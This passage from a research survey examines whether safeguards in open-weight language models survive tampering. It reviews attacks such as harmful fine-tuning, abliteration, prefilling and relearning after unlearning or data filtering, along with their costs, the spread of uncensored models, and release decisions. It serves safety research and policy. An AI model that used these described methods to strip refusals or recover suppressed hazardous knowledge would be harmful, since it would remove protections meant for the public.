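TAR did best of the five defended versions, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before tampering, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. The rule about lost quality compares each attacked model with the version its developer released, so it doesn't count this earlier damage against TAR.

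Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. Four of the defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two post-trained models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to below 0.1, yet the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. TAR lowered average harmfulness slightly on one model and had no effect on the other two. An earlier version of the paper named Triplet as a leading defence, but the August 2026 version concludes that current defences largely fail.

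The defences did better against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited the length of the fine-tuning and made nearly all of its data harmless, then adjusted two of the defences to resist that attack. On Qwen3-8B, the Booster defence lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher for every version of both defences. Such defences may help prevent accidental damage or deter someone who makes one half-hearted attempt.

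Most of this evidence comes from small models. In TamperBench's preliminary tests, harmful fine-tuning raised the score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and that of Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a smaller version. Kuo and colleagues found that abliteration broke 38 per cent of prompts on a 1-billion-parameter model with SEAM, 41 per cent at 3 billion and 73 per cent at 8 billion. These results don't suggest that size alone protects refusals. But the large models in TamperBench had no added defences, and the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* notes that nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps needed to break a defence changes with model size. Each step takes more compute on a larger model, so a defence that is trivial to break at 8 billion parameters might take a fairly large amount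 of compute to break at a trillion.

Better measurements would help show how well these safeguards survive. Most tests measure a model only before and after an attack. *TamperTest*, a framework from ICLR 2026, tracks the model's safety and abilities throughout fine-tuning, which should show roughly when a safeguard fails and how much of the model's usefulness the attacker has lost by then.

### Whether secrecy would have helped

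Hiding how these defences work would have made little difference. Abliteration finds the refusal signal by running prompts through the model, and prefilling requires no knowledge of the defence. The attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated came from the defenders' own tests. Understanding TAR did help them design the steadier attack, but an attacker who kept trying different settings could have found it by chance.

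The early TAR model that answered biosecurity questions in a new format comes closest to a leaked secret. Its developers wanted to remove the knowledge, but a user could recover some of it without changing the weights. This was a failure of confidentiality, though it exposed the dangerous material itself, and the user didn't need to learn anything about the safeguard to get it.

The threat model was too narrow because it left out abliteration and prefilling. Tamirisa and colleagues stated that they considered only attackers who fine-tune, and Wang and colleagues made a similar choice. It is reasonable for researchers to study one attack at a time, but an attacker won't stick to one and will probably try the easiest first. ART has the opposite gap, since it covers abliteration but leaves fine-tuning as easy as before.

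A broader threat model wouldn't have prevented the other failures. Qi and colleagues' repeated runs and most of the attacks in TamperBench used fine-tuning, which TAR and RepNoise explicitly claimed to resist. In these cases the defenders had named the right kind of attack but tested too few versions of it, or ran each version too few times. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers test the defences, the best result is resistance to several hundred steps.

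Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as manufacturers of safes do. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and a buyer can decide whether that is long enough. A comparable rating for a released model would have to list the permitted kinds of tampering, the total number of steps, the number of repeated attempts and the worst result. When *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reviewed developers' public disclosures, few had published anything like this, and it found no sign that developers of released models were comprehensively testing what the models could do once someone had removed the safeguards.

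## Does leaving the knowledge out work better than refusing to use it?

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, so a developer may instead try to erase that knowledge or never teach it to the model. The developer then needs to keep the knowledge itself hidden, as well as make the safeguard hard to remove.

A dangerous fact can be in one of three states in a released model:

- **Refused.** The weights contain the fact, and the model declines to state it.
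- **Suppressed.** The weights still contain the fact, but unlearning has made the model answer as if it didn't know.
- **Absent.** The model never learned the fact, or the developer has completely erased it.

Elicitation recovers facts in the first two states, but the model has to relearn an absent fact. Someone asking questions can't tell a suppressed fact from an absent one, because the model gets the answer wrong either way.

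### Telling erased facts from hidden ones

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure exactly. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the weights after ordinary training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the information if

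$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, a true answer of 1949 would have produced the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. This is a very strict form of confidentiality, since even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns nothing. It applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

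Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the dates of unrelated events.
2. Run the unlearning procedure on all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the other fifth.

Working mainly with Llama 3 8B, Deeb and Roger applied unlearning methods, then retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. The retraining can't have taught the model the test facts, so any that returned must have already been in the weights. They recovered at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy for every unlearning method they tried that kept the model useful. One was RMU, a well-known method that pushes the model's intermediate values in a random direction when it processes hazardous text.

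The test is less conclusive when it fails to recover the facts, because a different attack might still succeed. Deeb and Roger also warn that unlearning can look more robust than it is if researchers test it on facts they have just added by fine-tuning.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the knowledge that two methods, including RMU, had supposedly removed. Unrelated data can't supply the missing facts, so the training must have brought out knowledge the models still had. In some cases, just rephrasing the questions or adding five worked examples raised accuracy more than tenfold.

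### Two models with the same answers

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether these methods fail only because they imitate ignorance badly. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model until its outputs closely matched those of the English-only model, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model still learned it much faster.

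Another network, which started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Models that give nearly identical answers can therefore differ greatly in how well their safeguards resist removal, and measuring the difference requires changing the weights.

One way to make unlearning last may be to suppress the knowledge and then distil the model into a fresh network. The new network learns only from the old one's outputs, which don't contain the suppressed knowledge.

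Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also propose a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. A higher $\alpha$ makes relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power.

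That result comes from small models and artificial tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but it lowered the general-knowledge score by almost 5 per cent and did not clearly outperform rival methods. Lee and colleagues suspect that they used too little data to repair the model, only 0.015 per cent of the amount used in its original training.

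### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) left the knowledge out of the training data from the start. The knowledge was biology related to bioweapons but fairly harmless in itself. They used a language model to pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers on such subjects, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 per cent of the total, went straight into the training data.

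The strong filter discarded every document that the blocklist flagged. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training. For the last 50 billion, which came from higher-quality sources, it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier that let some of them back in. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power for training. The blocklist caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents in a mixed test set, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

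They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters. The usual multiple-choice test of this knowledge was a poor guide because always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so they used two stricter versions. One drops every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone. The other hides the options and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability. Guessing scores 25 per cent on both.

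| Model | Stricter multiple choice | Options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored near chance when the answer options were hidden. They still scored above chance on multiple choice, so they may have kept some knowledge or learned some test-taking tricks. Their average score on four tests of general ability barely dropped.

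### Attacks on the filtered models

The main attack fine-tuned each model on two passes through 24,453 papers, including the sources of the test questions. This took 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues put their resistance at more than ten times that of the best earlier safeguards. They compared filtering directly with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its processing of hazardous subjects. They left out TAR because it had proved fragile and damaged the model in earlier tests.

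They also fine-tuned the models on unrelated encyclopedia articles. The filtered models' scores didn't change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. By the logic of Doshi and Stickland's experiment, this is good evidence that the filtered knowledge is absent.

An attacker's choice of data matters too. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 80,000 of the documents they had removed, the models learned less per token than they did from the scientific papers. Another experiment added false biology to the training data in the hope that an attacker would have to undo it, but this had no clear benefit and sometimes raised the models' scores.

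The filter has a more basic weakness: an attacker can put the missing knowledge into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on paper abstracts. The filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, because a model that can read and reason can use a text it has never seen. The attacker doesn't have to change the weights, and a search tool could supply the texts automatically. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models blocked this attack, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied text.

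Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested small models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After fine-tuning on harmful requests, the filtered model scored 0.56 to 0.57 for harmful compliance, and the unfiltered one scored 0.54 to 0.55. When the attacker instead put examples of compliance in the prompt, the filtered model did worse, scoring 0.85 against the unfiltered model's 0.67. O'Brien and colleagues suspect filtering didn't help because complying with a request or being rude requires no precise facts.

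Even for knowledge, filtering has mixed results. Casper and colleagues list OpenAI's gpt-oss as a case where it did not work, and note that developers rarely publish enough detail for others to work out why. It is also unclear whether a filter can separate offensive hacking from defensive cybersecurity, or whether a model can piece together hazardous knowledge from harmless documents that pass the filter.

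### Larger models and other subjects

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents filtered out, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

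The factor of 7,000 measures the model's lack of knowledge before an attack, but relearning can still be quick. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the same kind of filter on a model with about 1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only 230,000 tokens of medical papers, it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

This is far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two figures measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi count the tokens a model needs to predict medical text well, whereas O'Brien and colleagues test whether it can answer questions. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them.

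Glarou and Jaggi's own method, DETER, adds active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the developer takes one step that increases the model's error on some of the removed medical documents. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 100,000 tokens to undo document filtering alone, 150,000 if the developer had also applied RMU, and 2.09 million with DETER. The model got somewhat worse at biology, but its general performance barely changed. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the number used to train the model.

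Filtering is also the usual safeguard for biological models, which train on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in the larger models than in the smaller ones, and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

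These experiments give a first idea of how the cost of relearning grows with model size. Suppose it follows a power law, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $C_0$ is the known cost at size $N_0$:

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{k}$$

If $k$ is 1, attacking a model ten times as large takes ten times the resources. The exponents in the table are rough calculations from the smallest and largest models with usable figures.

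| Safeguard | Model sizes | Approximate $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, medicine (Glarou and Jaggi) | 113 million to 1 billion | 0.9 |
| DETER, medicine (Glarou and Jaggi) | 113 million to 1 billion | 1.8 |
| Filtering, viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 150 million to 3 billion | 1.2 to 1.5 |

Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler form of suppression on their largest model, so the figure for DETER is especially uncertain. Researchers also disagree about whether larger models need more or less fine-tuning to relearn the knowledge, relative to their original training. Rathi and Radford found that they need less, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need more. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

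### The most a safeguard can be worth

However hard it is to undo a safeguard, an attacker can always try to get a comparable model some other way. The protection is therefore worth at most the cheapest of three options:

$$C_{\text{attack}} = \min(C_{\text{undo}},\ C_{\text{train}},\ C_{\text{other}})$$

Someone who wants the missing knowledge can undo the safeguard, train a similar model from scratch, or use a different model that already has the knowledge. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, the last option takes almost no effort or money. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which anyone can download, scored 65 per cent on the stricter multiple-choice test, well above the 43 per cent scored by O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. Filtering one model therefore achieves little while a better unfiltered one is available.

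If no such model existed, the cost of training would set the limit. Each full training run took O'Brien and colleagues about 15,600 H100 chip-hours, or about $62,500 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues use. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full fine-tuning attack on such a model costs about $50, so undoing the filter costs less than a thousandth as much as training the model.

The $50 covers only computing, and O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder to get. The datasets and tests they borrowed cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data. This is a real obstacle for the first attacker, but later attackers can avoid the expense if the first one shares the dataset or the altered model.

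### How quickly the protection loses value

Computing gets cheaper every year, so a safeguard that is expensive to undo today may be cheap to undo later. A forum estimate from July 2026 calculates how expensive it would have to be now. It assumes that the developer wants the cost to stay above $10,000 for three years, perhaps while governments prepare other defences. If costs fall by a factor of $r$ each year, the cost today has to be at least

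$$\$10{,}000 \times r^3$$

The estimate uses two values of $r$. The lower value, 1.4, is about the factor by which better hardware alone cuts costs each year. The higher value, 4.2, also includes more efficient training methods, which have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year.

| Yearly fall in cost | Fall over three years | Cost needed today |
|---|---|---|
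| 1.4-fold | 2.7-fold | About $27,000 |
| 4.2-fold | 74-fold | About $740,000 |

Undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $200, according to the forum estimate. Safeguards for a model of that size would therefore have to become roughly 140 times as expensive to undo at the slower rate, or 3,700 times (about $740,000) at the faster one. The target at the faster rate is impossible for this model, because $740,000 is almost twelve times the cost of training a new one.

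More protection is possible for larger models. If $200 is right for 7 billion parameters, the exponents for filtering in the table above give a cost of between $13,000 and $200,000 for 700 billion. Most of that range meets the $27,000 target, but none of it meets the $740,000 one. With DETER's exponent, the cost would be about $800,000. These figures extrapolate trends from models with at most 3 billion parameters to one more than 200 times as large, so they are little more than guesses.

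The other inputs are uncertain too. Maiwald and colleagues' $50 figure is a quarter of the forum's, although four such attacks would cost about $200. Both figures come from a test of proxy knowledge, which may be easier or harder to relearn than the skills needed to make a weapon. The threefold yearly gain from better training methods is an average over irregular jumps, and it describes the training of new models. An attacker who fine-tunes an existing model can't change its design, so the cost of relearning may fall more slowly than the cost of training a new model.

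The $10,000 threshold is arbitrary. Someone who can pay for a laboratory to turn a model's advice into a pathogen might not be put off by another $10,000 for computing.

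## Which lessons from software protection carry over to released models?

Undoing the data filter in *Deep Ignorance* costs roughly $200, but only the first attacker has to pay, because that person can post the altered weights online for everyone else to download for free. Game publishers had the same problem, since one working pirate copy could supply everyone. The table compares the two fields and lists which goal each feature affects.

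| Feature | Protected software | Released model | Goal affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The attacker owns the machine and can retry without limit | The same, but the largest models need expensive hardware | Both |
| Recall | The vendor can't retrieve copies but can change keys for future content | The developer can't retrieve copies, and users need nothing more from it | Both |
| Timing | The defence stays fixed while attacks improve | The same | Both |
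| Sharing | One leaked key or cracked copy serves everyone | One altered copy serves everyone | Both, but mainly removal |
| Target | Often a short, exact key | A behaviour spread across the weights, which can fail by degrees | Both |
| Quality after the attack | A cracked program usually works fully | A tampered model may lose ability | Removal |
| Missing parts | Deleting a licence check exposes a complete program | Deleting a refusal can't supply knowledge the model never learned | Both |
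| Skill | Attackers need reverse engineering | Simple tools and AI agents can do much of the work | Both, but mainly removal |

### How quickly altered models spread

In several recent cases, people published an altered version of a model within days of its release. According to a blog post by the company Engenious, the weights of Qwen3.8-27B came out on Friday 14 August 2026, and an independent uploader posted a version without refusals on Saturday. A version for ordinary computers followed on Sunday, and by Monday people had downloaded Saturday's version 4,285 times.

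Removing refusals from much larger models doesn't seem to take much longer. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July 2026. By 2 August, a user called Uniboshi had posted *Kimi-K3-Abliterated-V1* on Hugging Face, the main public library of models. The upload alone doesn't prove that the refusals are gone or that the model still works well.

Less than two weeks after OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, VentureBeat reported that the researcher Jack Morris had turned the smaller one back into something like a model that had only been pretrained, with fewer restrictions. Ollama, a service for running models on personal computers, also offers huihui_ai's *gpt-oss-abliterated*, with a counter that apparently shows 139,400 downloads.

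Pirates needed more than two months to crack *Spyro*, whose programmers designed its copy-protection checks to resist removal. It is unfair to compare refusal training with those checks, because developers generally design it to resist adversarial prompts rather than removal.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) measures the spread more systematically. The researchers searched Hugging Face for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, meaning models whose refusals had been deliberately removed. They found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 per original. The people who remove refusals are mostly not the people who repackage the results. Of at least 1,055 accounts that published originals, only 24 per cent also published copies. Others made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals.

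If Hugging Face deletes an original model, copies remain under other accounts and on other services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) still describes deletion as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Platforms could probably achieve more by acting against the accounts that repackage models, because three of them made 52 per cent of the copies.

In late 2025 a free tool called Heretic made it possible to abliterate a model with a single command. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month before its release and about 338 a month afterwards. Heretic produced roughly half of the later total, so the use of other methods seems to have grown too, perhaps because there were more models to alter.

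The number of altered models is a poor measure of how much people use them. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, and classified a quarter of these applications as explicitly malicious. The number of new applications began to rise quickly in mid-2025, before Heretic existed, as Ollama made models easier to run. An AI model classified the applications and nobody checked its accuracy, so all these figures are approximate.

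In an earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The platform had flagged only 16.5 per cent of them as not suitable for all audiences. The two studies used different search methods, so their totals aren't directly comparable.

Unlike most software pirates, people who alter models can often work openly. OpenAI and Alibaba released gpt-oss and Qwen3.8-27B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them. The largest repackager takes public requests. Venice.ai, which sells access to uncensored models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model.

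### Control, recall and time

Controlling the machine helps people find hidden keys and edit models, but few people own one that can run the largest models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect well-resourced attackers to account for most of the added risk from these models, because running and fine-tuning them takes so much computing power.

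Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, is less reassured. In CTC Sentinel (2026), he points out that someone with the hardware could run an altered model in a permissive country and sell access to anyone. He therefore wants companies that rent out computing power to check on customers who run such models at scale. Publishers of offline games had no similar way to intervene, because pirates could play on ordinary consoles.

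A streaming service can't retrieve a leaked key, but it can encrypt its next film with a new one, and customers have to return to the service to watch it. Someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from the developer, so they don't have to install a corrected version if the developer publishes one. The developer therefore can't undo the leak of a secret or stop people from using a version with weak refusals.

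The developer must also choose a defence before release, while attackers can use methods invented later. Game publishers could accept this because a large share of their sales came early, but a dangerous model may be just as harmful in its third year as in its first week. Delaying attackers helps only if other people use the time, for example to fix vulnerable software or improve the screening of DNA orders.

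### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a cipher key, which is either right or wrong, refusals can fail by degrees, even before anyone tampers with the model. Hadley's organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism, and the models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. When the stated purpose changed from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent. Two of the models already had their refusals removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Tampering therefore removed a safeguard that was already fairly weak against people willing to lie about their purpose.

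Partial failure can also help the developer. Suppose a dangerous task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right independently. At 95 per cent accuracy per step, it completes the task 36 per cent of the time, but at 80 per cent accuracy, only about 1 per cent of the time. A modest loss of accuracy could therefore make a tampered model much less useful, although a careful attacker would check its answers against other sources.

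Whether tampering causes such a loss depends on who does it. CTC Sentinel reports that altered models can perform measurably worse and behave differently in other ways. But OpenAI's researchers kept gpt-oss's general abilities intact when they removed its refusals, and Kuo and colleagues largely preserved general abilities when they used abliteration. A less skilled attacker can download the best version someone else has made.

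Filtering knowledge out of a model's training data differs from adding a licence check, because the program behind a licence check is complete. Filtering is more like releasing a game demo without the later levels, which nobody can get by cracking the demo. But only the publisher has those levels, whereas much of the biology that developers filter out is in published papers.

Leaving knowledge out of a model may still help if finding the right papers takes expertise. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web for answers in their field better than novices do, and that the same could be true of models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

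AI agents are making tampering easier for people without technical training. Fine-tuning a large model takes engineering skill, which AI companies are trying to automate, so an attacker can use one model to help alter another. The attacker may not need to collect harmful examples. Tse and colleagues cite research in which researchers could get a model with its refusals intact to write the examples they then used to remove those refusals. This shortcut doesn't work for relearning, because a model that had never learned the dangerous material couldn't write accurate examples. An agent could still find and sort relevant papers, which would reduce the work of preparing data. Agents can also help with reverse engineering, which affects hidden keys.

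### Three views of safeguards in released weights

Some people expect every safeguard in released weights to fail, and Hadley nearly agrees. He thinks guardrails in a thin layer above a capable model will probably always be removable, because removal takes few resources, needs no special access and produces copies that circulate as freely as the original. But he doesn't rule out a better safeguard. He wants refusals that nobody can remove without destroying the abilities that make the model worth taking, and he calls building them one of the most valuable unsolved problems in AI safety. He thinks that until someone solves it, developers may have to restrict the release of highly capable models or withhold them.

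Casper and colleagues want to make removal as burdensome as possible, and argue that several imperfect measures can together provide useful protection. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a similar case for building defences into the weights and gives TAR as a promising example, though later tests make TAR a weak example. Casper and colleagues admit that raising the cost of removal may not achieve much, since even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may cost only tens of dollars.

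The main problem with this approach is that attackers can share the cost. A defence that costs $10,000 to break would deter most individuals, but not a company or a group of enthusiasts who planned to publish the result. The approach probably works best for abilities that few people want, since nobody may bother to restore and share them. Removing ordinary refusals is different, because thousands of people want uncensored chatbots for reasons unrelated to weapons.

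A third group puts more trust in leaving the knowledge out of the training data. Tse and colleagues argue that "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* also cites evidence that filtering prevents misuse more robustly, but it describes safeguards for released models as immature overall. Filtering has better evidence behind it than tamper-resistant refusals do, though Tse and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop an attacker from supplying the knowledge in a prompt.

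The quality of the filter matters too. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology-related sources. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this cut, and compared the two. gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data seems to have had little effect. This doesn't conflict with the results of *Deep Ignorance*, which used a much stricter filter.

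These views partly reflect different ideas of whom a safeguard has to stop. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the model developer's. A safeguard that stops only ordinary users and skilled developers would be useful if attackers worked alone, but a professional team can publish an altered model that an ordinary user then downloads. Tse and colleagues therefore consider how the groups interact more important than what any one of them can do.

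### Release decisions that assume removal

A developer who expects attackers to remove the safeguards can measure what the model would do without them. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for gpt-oss that determined attackers could remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it. Wallace and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, before its release to make it as dangerous as they could.

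Researchers considered an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, but lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They brought the model's refusal rate close to zero by using reinforcement learning to reward compliance with harmful requests.

For biology, they also trained gpt-oss to browse the web and answer questions from specialist datasets. To improve its troubleshooting, they had another model insert errors into published laboratory procedures, then trained gpt-oss to find the errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions.

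A test of the intact model can mislead. On a set of written questions about biological threats, the release candidate scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the harmful fine-tuning it scored higher than human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues then compared the altered model with models attackers could already use. It did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged below its high-risk threshold in both subjects. In outside biology tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an earlier released model, with web browsing. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They hadn't fine-tuned the other models in the same way, so they probably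 overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

This reasoning holds even if the refusals are removed, so it is much more reliable than a promise that they will survive. But it justifies a release only when the model without its refusals isn't especially dangerous, and it can't be used to make a dangerous model safe. It also depends on which models are already available. Each release raises the baseline for the next, and Tse and colleagues warn that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

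Few other developers have reported tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025. The developers of six families mentioned choosing training data for safety, but only the developer of gpt-oss reported tests of tampering. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or a staged release. They may have done some of this work without reporting it.

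By July 2026, Hadley could find no major release whose developer had tried to remove the model's safeguards and published the results. He overlooked OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, but his complaint seems fair for most other releases. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models, published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* before Moonshot AI had released the weights. Hadley notes that they tested Moonshot's hosted version, with its safety training intact. Its guardrails didn't stop it from trying to develop attacks on software, but nobody outside the company knew what it would do after someone altered it.

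The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats harmful fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of a released model. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese developer Z.AI, turn this into a rule for releases. A developer should publish the weights without restrictions only if the risk would remain acceptable after someone had removed the safeguards or fine-tuned the model for harm. If the risk would be higher but tolerable, the developer should limit access or release the model in stages, and if it would be unacceptable, suspend the release.

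Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI opened it to more users through its own service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives a developer time to find problems before the weights are public, after which it can no longer withdraw the model.
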